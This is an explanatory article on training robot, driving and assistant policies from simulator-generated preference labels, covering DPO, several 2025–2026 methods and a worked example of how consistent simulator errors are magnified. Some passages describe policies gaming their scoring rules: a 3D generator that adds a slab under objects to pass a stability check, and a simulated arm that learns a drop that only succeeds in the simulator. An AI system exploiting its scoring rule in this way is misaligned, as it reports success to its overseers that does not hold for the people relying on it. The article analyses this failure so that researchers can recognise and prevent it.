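# Preference labels from a simulator in place of human feedback, and whether the trained policies transfer

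## What simulator labels replace, and why they are used

Preference training teaches a machine-learning system from pairs of possible actions for the same situation, each with a label that marks the better action. In the best-known version, a person supplies the label. With simulator labels, a program works out what each action would lead to, scores the results, and marks the action with the higher score. Researchers train robots and driving software this way, and they train chat assistants in a related way, with one language model simulating the user for another. Simulator labels are cheap and plentiful, but the system learns whatever scores well in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong, so an improvement there may not show up on a real robot, on a real road or with a real user.

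Suppose a robot arm has to put a can into a basket, and its software proposes two movements. One lowers the can over the middle of the basket and lets go. The other comes in low, at an angle, and scrapes the rim. A person watching short clips of both would probably choose the first, perhaps without being able to explain why. A simulator instead uses a model of the arm, the can and the basket to compute where each will be a few thousandths of a second later, and repeats the calculation until the movement is over. A short script then checks whether the can is in the basket. If only one movement passes, it is labeled as the preferred one. If both pass, the script has to compare them on a finer measure, such as how hard the can hit the rim.

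This is a real task from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated robot tasks. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked the set for errors. RoboTwin uses its script to grade robot software one attempt at a time, but the same script could also label pairs of attempts.

### From a marked pair to a trained policy

The arm's software is a policy, a trained system that chooses an action in a given situation. For a car, the action is a path over the next few seconds, and for a chat assistant, it is a reply. A rollout is the sequence of states that follows from running an action or a whole policy in a simulator or in the world. A scoring rule is the formula or check that turns a rollout into a number or a verdict, like the script in the basket example. A preference pair is two candidate actions for the same situation, with the better one marked.

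In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that preference labels from people could train modern neural networks. They gave people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which clip was better. They used the answers to fit a reward model, a second network that scores each action, so that the clips people preferred tended to get higher total scores. The policy then trained on those scores, and people had to judge less than 1% of what it did.

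Reinforcement learning lets a policy try actions, scores the results, and makes the actions that scored well more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred action in each pair relative to the rejected one.

Both methods usually keep the new policy close to a reference policy, the policy as it stood before preference training. In DPO, this constraint is part of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what it was fitted on. A policy that drifts far from that behaviour can get high scores that mean very little.

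In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues repeated their training runs with a "synthetic oracle", a program that answered each query immediately by picking the clip with the higher score under the task's built-in reward. They wanted a baseline to compare with the human feedback. Researchers now often use such programs instead of people to avoid the expense and delay of human labelling.

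### Where automatic labels come from

The most literal simulator labels come from a physics or traffic simulator and a scoring rule. *PhysMoDPO* (Zhang, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) trains a policy that turns a written instruction into the movement of a human-like body. The method samples several movements for each instruction, has a simulated body carry them out, and scores each result on how far it departs from the planned movement, how much the feet slide, and how well it still fits the text. When one movement beats another on every score, the two become a preference pair for DPO, and no person reviews them.

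Such a rule applies the same standard every time, which no group of people does. It also leaves out anything nobody wrote into it. A passenger in a car would notice, without instructions, whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed. Fixed rules cover collisions, progress and smoothness but often miss these qualities, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026).

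A learned simulator replaces the hand-built physics with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses one to rank robot movements. Given the current camera image and a candidate movement, the network predicts a compressed representation of the image the robot would see afterwards. A movement scores higher the closer this prediction is to an image of the goal. Because the network was trained on limited data and its predictions can be noisy, *NORA-1.5* adds a second score, at half the weight, for staying close to a demonstrator's movement.

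Learned simulators are attractive because nobody has to model the can. However, according to *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025), they generally do not let a user set shapes, materials or contact properties the way a physics engine does. A more basic difference from human evaluation is that the network's score measures how much one predicted picture resembles another, whereas a person checks whether the can is in the basket.

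Language models supply the remaining kind of label, and they can do two jobs, one of which is judging which of two behaviors is better. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model assesses two stretches of simulated traffic control against every objective, then marks the first as better, the second as better, or neither when it is not confident. The researchers discard the undecided pairs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the use of language models as judges to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle.

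The other use of a language model is to play the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give a language model a goal, such as getting a text shortened, and have it converse with the assistant in training. Two other models then score the whole conversation. The scores are used directly in reinforcement learning, so the study is evidence about simulated users, not preference pairs. A language model is the automatic evaluator closest in form to a person, since it can judge anything that can be put into words. But it plays the user from an instruction, and mostly does not rephrase confusingly, skip steps or get annoyed the way real people do.

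These categories overlap. The traffic simulator in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) is a neural network, but the labels come from automatic checks on safety, traffic rules and physical feasibility. The simulator replays one recorded scene several times with different random seeds, and the checks sort the simulated behaviour into reasonable and abnormal. Errors in either the network's predictions or the checks can make a label wrong.

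### Why researchers make the swap

The obvious reason to use simulator labels is cost. Lambert puts a single human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a label from a language model at less than one cent. But the cost of a human label depends heavily on what the person has to compare. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, which is also less than a cent each. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds per pair because the clips were so short, whereas comparing two long technical answers takes longer.

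The number of pairs to compare also grows faster than the number of candidates. In *CHOP* (2026), a robot navigation project, eight annotators compared pairs of possible paths drawn over the robot's camera view and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Two annotators worked on each scene, and every path was paired with every other, so a scene with ten paths would require 45 comparisons. A program can score each of the ten paths once and get all 45 labels by sorting the scores. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes such a scheme for robots, which replaces the annotator with a score for progress on the task and drops pairs whose scores are too close to be informative.

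The simulation itself can be cheap, as work on driving shows. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a traffic simulator that covers 7.2 million kilometres per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It runs 360,000 times faster than real time and costs under $5 per million kilometres. The full training run of 1.6 billion kilometres took less than ten days and, at that rate, cost less than $8,000. It used reinforcement learning and no preference pairs, but anyone labelling pairs with a traffic simulator also pays for simulated driving.

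Gigaflow is cheap partly because its vehicles receive the positions and speeds of their neighbours as numbers and never have to interpret camera images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that simulators that render realistic images, such as CARLA, run far more slowly, which makes them less suitable for training on this scale. The cost of a simulated kilometre is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the simulator models.

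Robot training is limited more often by time than by money. A physical arm carries out one movement at a time, and someone has to put the objects back between attempts. Hung and colleagues describe their learned simulator as a way to make improvement depend on available computing power, since it can assess large batches of movements without moving the robot.

Safety is another reason to use a simulator. Learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone can safely gather on real roads, and a policy early in its training should not be driving on them. Suh and colleagues make a milder form of this argument for chat assistants, noting that a half-trained model does not harm a simulated user.

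Simulators can also give more repeatable labels than people do. People disagree with each other, and they need more training for harder judgments. For *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators compared driving paths for added danger. Even some of the researchers produced noisy labels at first, and annotators without task-specific training were less consistent. A physics simulator can be much more consistent. Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded robot attempts with bit-for-bit identical results, which let them change one setting and see its effect. Repeatable labels can still be wrong, however, and the stability of simulated users depends on keeping the same model. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

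Finally, a simulator records quantities that no observer can see, including every contact, force and speed. When a can shoots out of RoboTwin's basket, the event that launches it lasts four milliseconds and falls between two video frames, so a viewer sees the can fly out but not the cause.

Simulator labels can depend on things a human supervisor cannot see. The standard versions of the robot tasks in the 2017 experiments penalised large torques, the twisting forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torque, so a reward that includes it represents human preferences badly. An engineer worried about worn-out motors might well want the penalty back. Either choice is defensible, and labels that count torque may be more useful, but they no longer stand in for the judgment of a person watching a clip.

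### Performance in the simulator and in the world

In-simulator performance is a policy's score in a simulator, usually the one that labelled its training data. Real-world performance is the same policy's result on physical hardware, on real roads or with real people. The transfer gap is in-simulator performance minus real-world performance, for the same policy on the same measure. In robotics it is usually called the sim-to-real gap, which Wong and colleagues define in this way. If a robot arm gets a can into a basket in 90 of 100 simulated attempts and 60 of 100 physical ones, the gap is 30 percentage points.

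A policy can have a small gap between simulation and hardware and still perform badly. An arm that fails nine times out of ten in both has a gap of zero. Wong and colleagues also ask that methods which rank high in simulation rank high on hardware. This is arguably the more useful property for someone choosing between two ways of training a policy, because the better policy still scores higher in a simulator that overstates every policy's success rate by the same 30 points.

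Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulated user, and it earned higher scores with that simulator. When 283 people took part in a study comparing it with the assistant it had started from, it won about 51% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. The gain disappeared with real people, although its loss can't be calculated by subtracting one result from the other, because the simulator result is a judge's score and the human result is a share of wins.

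A result like this raises the question of whether the label matches the judgment a person would make about the same rollout, and the separate question of whether the simulated outcome matches what would happen in reality.

A simulator can predict the outcome correctly and still produce a label that differs from what a person would choose. Suppose the physics is perfect and two movements both leave a can in a basket, but one drops it from a height and dents it. A script that checks only the can's final position, and breaks ties by speed, may rank the movement that dents the can higher. Similarly, a program that measures progress against a single demonstration may give a lower score to a rollout that completes the task in another, equally valid way.

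In one of the RoboTwin attempts that Zhou and colleagues traced, the error came from the physics engine rather than the script. The policy placed the can inside the basket and released it. The physics engine then registered a collision with the basket wall that had not happened, the can shot out at 22 metres per second, and the script recorded a failure. That label was correct for the simulated outcome, and a person watching the video would also have seen that the can was not in the basket.

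Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for conversations in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in a customer-service test in place of the simulator, and measured separately whether simulated users behave like people and whether automatic assessments of the conversation agree with people's. When a language model only compares two finished answers, as in Constitutional AI, there is no simulated outcome that could be wrong, so the only question is whether its choice matches human judgment.

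Using human labellers again therefore solves only part of the problem. In the 2017 robot experiments, human contractors compared clips of simulated robots. However carefully they chose, they could not have learned from the clips whether a physical robot would have moved that way.

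## How a simulator turns two candidate actions into a label

A simulator only computes what would happen after one action. To get a label from it, researchers also need other candidate actions to compare, a scoring rule, and a rule for choosing which two candidates to pair. Most methods combine these in the same loop:

1. Take one situation, such as a camera image with an instruction, and sample several candidate actions from the current policy.
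2. Put the simulator in that situation and run one candidate forward, then reset it and do the same for each of the others.
3. Apply the scoring rule to every rollout.
4. Choose two candidates with different results.
5. Store the situation together with the winner and the loser.
6. Retrain the policy on the stored pairs, for example with DPO.
7. Sample new candidates from the retrained policy and repeat.

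Resetting the simulator keeps the comparison fair because every candidate starts from the same state. Fresh candidates matter because a policy that has stopped making a mistake learns little from more examples of it.

Language-model agents, which use software to carry out multi-step tasks, can learn in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AgentQ, a method in which the agent attempts each task several times and an automatic check scores every attempt. The highest-scoring attempt is labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected.

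### PhysMoDPO from start to finish

PhysMoDPO, the method for turning written instructions into human-like movements, follows this loop closely. Its policy is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. Different noise gives a different movement for the same text, so Zhang and colleagues can get 12 candidates for an instruction by running the model 12 times.

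A generated movement is a list of joint positions and angles over time. The figure has no weight, so it can lean further than gravity would allow or glide across the floor on planted feet. To see how a body with mass would move, the researchers give each candidate to a controller, a second network that makes a simulated body follow the planned movement as closely as possible. If the plan is feasible, the body follows it closely. Otherwise the controller has to depart from the plan to keep the body balanced, and sometimes the body falls. The controller stays the same throughout training.

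Up to four rewards then score the executed movement:

- **Tracking:** the squared distance between the planned and the executed movement, with a minus sign, so that smaller departures score higher.
- **Sliding:** a penalty for the share of frames in which a foot is less than 5 centimetres above the ground and moving sideways faster than half a metre per second.
- **Text match:** the similarity between the instruction and the executed movement, after a pair of pretrained networks has turned each into a vector.
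- **Control:** the squared distance between particular joints and their target positions, again with a minus sign. This reward applies only when the instruction includes such targets, for instance a path for the left hand.

The method pairs two candidates only if one beats the other on every reward that applies. Suppose one movement slides less, tracks better and fits the text better, but its left hand ends up further from the target. The method doesn't pair these two, however small the difference at the hand. This rule discards many comparisons. If three rewards were unrelated, one of two random candidates would beat the other on all three a quarter of the time, so about 16 of the 66 pairs among 12 candidates would qualify. A fourth unrelated reward would halve that.

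PhysMoDPO computes the rewards from the executed movements but stores the two planned movements as the pair, because the generator only produces plans and has to learn from them. A label therefore means that this controller, in this simulator, got a better result from one plan than from the other.

Zhang and colleagues found that training the generator only on the contrast between winners and losers made it worse. Its control error, which measures how far the chosen joints end up from their targets after execution, rose from 0.1998 to 0.2348. The researchers therefore added supervised training on the winners, which teaches the generator to reproduce them. With that addition, the error fell to 0.1421 after one round.

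Two further rounds, each with new candidates from the improved generator, lowered it to 0.1324 and then 0.1298. The movements also became smoother. Most of the benefit of repetition came in the second round. Supervised training on the winners alone reached only 0.1536, so the rejected movements helped.

The tracking reward produced most of the drop in control error. Alone, it cut the error from 0.1998 to 0.1467 in one round of training, and adding the other three rewards lowered it only slightly more, to 0.1421. But Zhang and colleagues found that tracking alone favoured overly conservative movements, which makes sense because a body that hardly moves is easy to track. It also made training diverge sooner. By contrast, adding the text reward made the movements slightly jerkier, which the researchers attribute to more dynamic actions.

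These improvements are smaller when the starting generator is stronger. The original generator had been trained to control one joint at a time, while the test required controlling several. When the researchers retrained it on varying numbers of joints, its error was 0.0938 before any preference training, and PhysMoDPO reduced that only to 0.0923. Much of the larger gain apparently came from making up for this mismatch.

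### From a simulated body to a real robot

Zhang and colleagues next tried the generator on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with different proportions from the simulated human body. Without retraining the generator, they rescaled its movements to the robot's skeleton and had a controller trained for the G1 carry them out, first in simulation. The control error fell from 0.5954 for the original generator to 0.2918 after preference training. With the stronger generator as the starting point, it fell from 0.2372 to 0.2240. The gains therefore carried over to another body, and they were again much larger for the generator that started with the higher error.

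For the physical G1, the researchers trained another controller because the kind they had used in simulation is hard to run on real hardware. Twenty participants watched 40 paired videos of the real robot for each of two rival methods. Each pair showed one movement from PhysMoDPO and one from the rival. Participants chose which video was better on fit to the text, smoothness and stability, or answered that the two were similar. They favoured PhysMoDPO on all three criteria.

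This is better evidence than most simulator-label studies have, because it involves both real hardware and human judgment. It does not measure the transfer gap, because the two results are on different scales. It also compares whole methods, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from the labels.

Zhang and colleagues warn that relying on one fixed controller can bias the labels. If the controller falls over attempting a high kick that a trained person could perform, the label may favor a more cautious movement, and the generator then learns to avoid kicks. Even movements that a person had already performed produced some control error. When the researchers ran recorded human movements through the controller, with targets taken from the same recordings, the error was 0.0536, and on the simulated G1 it was 0.1894.

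The tests on the G1 used controllers other than the original one, as did a further simulated test on a second humanoid robot, the Unitree H1, where the error fell from 0.5121 to 0.2497. The labels therefore can't have reflected only the original controller's quirks. Controllers that learn from similar recordings may still share weaknesses, and the researchers suggest adding models that people have validated. The simulated ground was flat and empty, so the researchers removed instructions such as going upstairs, and the labels provide no information about those movements.

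The controller can also learn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills*, generate movements for two humanoids that shake hands, push or box. After training the generator on simulator preferences, they train the controller on the generator's new movements. In simulation, training the generator raised the share of movements executed successfully from 88.7% to 91.5%, and adapting the controller raised it to 92.2%. Repeating the whole procedure increased the share to 93.1% by the third round, but it fell to 92.5% in the fourth. Adapting the controller makes it less of an obstacle, but the generator and controller could also drift together towards movements that only this pair handles well.

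### RoboMonkey: distance from a demonstration

Running every candidate forward takes time, and some methods avoid it. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) labels single robot actions without any rollout. It starts with more than 40,000 recordings of a real robot arm, the WidowX, doing household-style tasks. Each recording contains a camera image, an instruction and the demonstrator's action at each moment. An action is seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed.

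For each recorded moment, an existing robot policy proposes a set of actions, and a clustering step reduces them to a smaller, varied set. A program then measures each proposal's distance from the demonstrated action, using the root mean squared error across the seven numbers that describe an action. In every possible pair, the closer action is labeled as preferred. Kwok and colleagues produced 20 million comparisons this way.

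These labels are automatic, but they are not strictly simulator labels, because nothing computes what the action would lead to. Distance from a demonstration can be a poor guide to consequences. A centimetre of error hardly matters while the arm is crossing empty space, but it can ruin a grasp when the fingers are closing around a cup. The distance measure also penalizes actions that differ from the demonstrator's but are equally good. However, the labels contain no errors from a physics engine, since the images and demonstrated actions come from a physical robot.

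RoboMonkey uses the labels to train a verifier rather than the policy. The verifier is a reward model that scores proposed actions while the robot is working. On the real robot, the policy proposes five actions. The system fits a probability distribution to them, draws 16 new candidates from it, and carries out the one the verifier scores highest. This takes about two thirds of a second per action, which is too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

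Kwok and colleagues tested the system on a physical WidowX arm with instructions, objects or distractors that were not in the recordings. The four tasks were stacking cups, lifting a hammer into a basket, putting a pepper on a plate and putting a banana in a basket. With ten attempts at each task, the policy succeeded 24 times out of 40 (60%) with the verifier and 14 times (35%) without it. With so few attempts, the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a simulator designed to match the same kind of robot, the verifier raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on more familiar tasks.

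The program computes a distance for every action, then reduces each pair of distances to a winner and a loser. To test whether this loses useful information, the researchers trained another verifier to predict the distance itself. The two did about equally well on familiar scenes, but on unfamiliar ones, with 64 candidates to choose from, the verifier trained on pairs picked actions with 6% less error. Its training still took into account how far apart the two actions in a pair were, so a narrow win counted differently from a clear one.

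### Direct Simulation Optimization: does the object stay upright?

*DSO* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) uses a physics engine to judge objects instead of movements. The policy is TRELLIS, a model that generates a three-dimensional version of an object from a picture. Its objects often look right but fall over. Here, the picture is the situation and the generated object is the candidate action.

The researchers took six pictures of each of about 13,000 objects and used TRELLIS to generate four versions per picture, for a total of 312,000. They placed each version upright on flat ground in the physics engine MuJoCo and ran the simulation until it settled. If it ended up tilted by less than 20 degrees, it counted as stable; otherwise it counted as unstable. About 72,000 were stable. Each preference pair consisted of a stable and an unstable version generated from the same picture.

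DPO on these pairs raised the share of stable objects from 85.1% to 95.1% in a test on 65 objects outside the training data. Li and colleagues' own method, which uses no pairs and makes stable objects more likely and unstable ones less likely, reached 99.0%. RoboMonkey did better with pairs, while Direct Simulation Optimization did better without them. A plausible reason is that a single object can be judged stable on its own, whereas a distance from a demonstration is mostly useful for ranking.

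In a second physics engine, Isaac Gym, the share of objects rated stable rose from 97.3% for the original generator to 99.3% after DPO, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. The two engines must therefore disagree about at least 12 in every 100 of the original objects, so many of the rejected examples in the training data may have been objects that Isaac Gym would have accepted.

A physical test could show which engine is more accurate. Li and colleagues 3D-printed some of their objects and show photographs of them standing, but they do not report how many they printed or how many fell. In the simulation, each object was also rigid and equally dense throughout, whereas printed objects are often partly hollow.

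After long training, the generator began to add a flat slab underneath its objects, which kept them upright but made them less like the picture. The simulated physics was accurate, since an object on a slab is harder to tip over, but the scoring rule didn't account for whether the slab belonged there.

### One step or everything that follows

RoboMonkey labels a single action without considering what happens afterward, while PhysMoDPO labels a whole movement by its result. Choosing between these approaches becomes difficult for tasks with many steps, because a program can easily detect that an attempt failed but not which step caused the failure.

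One solution is to apply the judgment to every action in both attempts. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains robot policies on human comparisons, assumes that if one attempt is better than another, each of its actions is probably better than the matching action in the other attempt. This makes full use of a single judgment. But if an arm picks up a can perfectly, carries it to the basket and drops it a second too early, its grasp counts as worse than a clumsy one in an attempt that succeeded.

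*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training software agents, recommends pairing single steps instead, taken from two attempts that reached the same web page in the same state and then diverged. A checker judges each step against the goal. If the goal calls for high priority, the action that sets the priority field to high is the winner and the action that sets it to low is the loser. Everything else in the pair is the same, so the policy can't learn from irrelevant differences. However, the checker has to detect a mistake as soon as it happens, and many mistakes only become visible later.

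A simulator allows a third approach because it can return to any earlier state. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to complete tasks with software tools in simulated environments. They first record one full attempt. At up to ten points along it, they restore the environment, sample two alternative steps, and let the model continue from each until the end. A program then checks whether the task was completed. If one step led to success and the other to failure, they become a pair. The continuations determine the label but are not included in the training data.

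This gives precise credit for long-term results but requires up to 21 complete attempts per task. The label also depends on the model that finishes the attempt, so a good step loses if the current model cannot follow it up, just as a feasible kick loses in PhysMoDPO if the controller cannot perform it. With 1,150 such pairs, Yuan and colleagues improved the model's average results on three separate tests of tool use by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Those tests were also software environments, so the results are not evidence about real users.

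### One total or agreement on every criterion

When a scoring rule has several parts, the simplest way to pick a winner is to compare the candidates' weighted sums. This ranks any two candidates unless their totals are equal. But somebody has to decide how many centimetres of missed target count as much as one frame of foot sliding, and the policy will learn that trade-off whether or not it is sensible.

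Zhang and colleagues compared the weighted total with their own rule, under which the winning action must be better on every measure. After one round of training, the control error was 0.1476 with the weighted total and 0.1421 with their rule, and the weighted total produced jerkier movements. It also did slightly worse than the tracking reward alone. The differences are modest, and the researchers report only one weighted version, so better weights might have closed the gap.

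Keeping a pair only when both criteria prefer the same action avoids having to weigh one against the other, and it makes the labels easier to defend. But the policy then gets no examples of a trade-off, and if smoother movements usually fit the text less well, few pairs will be kept.

Chen and colleagues instead keep a separate set of pairs for each criterion: one for tracking, one for friction, one for floating above the ground, and two for contact between the humanoids. The same movement can win in one set and lose in another, although in most sets the winner must also fit the text better. Training still uses weights to combine the sets. In simulation, the error in contact force fell from 577 newtons for the original generator to 491 with standard DPO and 428 with separate sets. The method has not been tested on physical robots.

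### Ties, and how bad the loser should be

Two candidates often get the same result, especially when the scoring rule only distinguishes success from failure. Most methods drop these pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains language models to do online research, keeps a pair only if the preferred attempt has a strictly higher score. Yuan and colleagues keep only pairs of one success and one failure. RoboMonkey's rule has no category for ties and labels the second action as preferred when they occur. This probably matters little for RoboMonkey, because two measured distances are hardly ever exactly equal. With a success-or-failure score, the same rule would produce many meaningless labels.

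Dropping ties also changes which situations the policy learns from. If a policy succeeds half the time, two independent attempts have different outcomes in 50% of cases. At a success rate of 90% the outcomes differ in 18% of cases, and at 99% in about 2%. The figures are the same for success rates of 10% and 1%. Preference pairs therefore come mostly from situations that the policy handles inconsistently, and tasks that it never completes supply none. Li and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their method, which needs a generator that produces at least some stable objects.

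A researcher can choose from the remaining pairs those whose scores are far apart or those whose scores are close. AgentQ takes the best and the worst attempt. *OffSeeker* pairs each of the top two attempts with each of the bottom two, which gives up to four pairs per task. A large difference in score makes it less likely that random noise has reversed the winner and the loser. But a policy may learn little from seeing a competent attempt beat a hopeless one, particularly if it rarely makes hopeless attempts any more.

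Some failures are so complete that the score no longer measures the quality of the movement. If a humanoid falls during a movement, Chen and colleagues exclude that movement from every set of pairs except the one for tracking. A fallen humanoid does not float and may hardly slide, so its movement could otherwise be preferred on those criteria.

The losing action can also be similar to the winning one but score much lower. In each *Davinci-Tool* pair, two steps, each about 70 tokens (words or parts of words) long, follow the same history, which averages about 3,300 tokens, yet one leads to success and the other to failure. Such pairs show which decision mattered, but their labels depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy, because a small error in the simulated outcome is enough to swap the winner and the loser.

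## How training on pairs magnifies a simulator's errors

One swapped label among thousands hardly changes a policy. But a simulator that is wrong about a kind of movement is usually wrong about it every time, and preference training moves the policy toward whatever is consistently labelled as better. The harm depends on how far training moves the policy, and the formulas behind DPO let us calculate it.

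### From scores to labels to a policy

Preference training assumes that every action a in a situation x has a hidden score, r(x, a), and that higher scores win more often. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual version of this assumption, the probability that a beats another action b is

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)))

where exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each action a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The same formula can be written as σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

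Training then looks for a policy with high scores that stays near the reference policy. Write π(a | x) for the probability that the new policy chooses a in situation x, and π₀(a | x) for the same probability under the reference policy. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) over the actions the new policy takes, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. A large β keeps the policy almost unchanged, and lowering it lets the policy move further for a slightly better score.

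This problem has an exact solution:

π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) × exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all actions, so that the new probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 6* of his course on preference training, Lambert shows why this policy is best. The objective can be rearranged into a term that doesn't depend on the policy, minus β times the divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula. A divergence is never negative, so the best policy makes it zero.

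DPO uses the solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the score, which gives r(x, a) = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) + β log Z(x), and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both actions in a pair, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the two policies:

loss = −average of log σ(β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)))

The loss is averaged over all stored pairs, where a is the preferred action and b is the rejected one. It falls when the policy raises the probability of a relative to b, compared with the reference policy.

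Some simulator errors cancel out in this calculation. If a simulator lowers the score of every action in a situation by the same amount, the comparisons and the best policy stay the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores makes them wrong without changing their ranking. Only errors that favour some actions over others are harmful.

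DPO can also magnify the effect of a wrong label. During training, it gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy's current ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but if the simulator swaps the winner and loser, the pair gets more weight the more strongly the policy favors the correct order.

### A drop that works only in the simulator

Suppose the robot arm in the can-and-basket example has three possible movements. Careful placement succeeds 90% of the time, both in the simulator and in reality. A fast drop succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator but only 40% in reality, perhaps because real cans bounce more. A fumble succeeds 10% of the time in both. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as DPO's.

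The reference policy uses careful placement 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Its simulated success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 82.5%. Its real success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 77%.

Suppose each label comes from one simulated run of each movement, and the researchers discard ties. The fast drop wins when it succeeds and careful placement fails, which happens in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of comparisons. It loses in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so it wins 68% of the untied pairs. On a real robot, it would win 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of comparisons and lose 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%, so careful placement would win 93% of the untied pairs.

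These labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if exp(r) is each movement's odds of success in the simulator: 9 for careful placement (90 to 10), 19 for the drop (95 to 5), and 1/9 for the fumble. With β = 1, the solution multiplies each reference probability by these odds:

- careful placement: 0.8 × 9 = 7.2
- fast drop: 0.1 × 19 = 1.9
- fumble: 0.1 × 1/9 = 0.011

Dividing by the total, 9.111, gives a policy that places carefully 79.0% of the time, drops 20.9% and fumbles 0.1%. Its simulated success rate rises to 90.9% and its real one to 79.5%.

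Setting β = 0.1 raises every factor to the tenth power, so the drop's advantage grows from 19/9 to about 1,758. The reference policy chose careful placement eight times as often as the drop, so the new policy chooses the drop 1,758 / 8, or about 220, times as often as careful placement. The new policy succeeds 95.0% of the time in the simulator and 40.2% in reality.

| β | Careful | Drop | Fumble | Simulated success | Real success |
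|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 15.2% | 1.2% | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 72.1% |
| 0.25 | 28.7% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 40.2% |

Mild optimisation improves both the simulated and the real score because it mostly removes fumbles, which the simulator models correctly. Once the fumbles are gone, the policy can raise its simulated score only by replacing careful placements with drops. Each percentage point gained this way in the simulator lowers the real score by ten. Strong optimisation therefore helps only the simulated score, which keeps rising all the way down the table, so the problem can't be detected from that score alone.

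Repeated rounds of training can have the same effect as a small β. If each round uses the policy from the previous round as its reference, the factors multiply. Ten rounds at β = 1 then lead to exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. A researcher who checks only that each round stays close to the last could miss the cumulative change.

The table assumes that training reaches the best policy for the labels, but it may not. As Lambert points out, the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two actions, so it can fall even as the preferred action becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability must then go to actions outside the pair, which the label does not rank. This may partly explain why the movement generator in PhysMoDPO got worse when it learned only from the contrast between preferred and rejected examples.

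### Random noise and consistent error

Collecting more pairs helps correct for random mistakes. Suppose the labels come from the real robot, where careful placement wins 93% of untied pairs against the drop, but a faulty sensor flips a fifth of the labels at random. Careful placement still wins 76% of the time (0.8 × 93.1 + 0.2 × 6.9). The standard error of that figure is about 4 percentage points with 100 pairs and 0.4 with 10,000. The flips shrink the apparent lead from 27 to 2 down to about 3 to 1, so the policy moves less at a given β, but it still moves toward careful placement.

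If the faulty simulator's labels are recorded perfectly, the drop wins 68% of them, give or take 5 points with 100 pairs and half a point with 10,000. The extra pairs only make the wrong answer more precise. The error can't be detected from the labels either, because a consistently wrong simulator produces data as orderly as a correct one.

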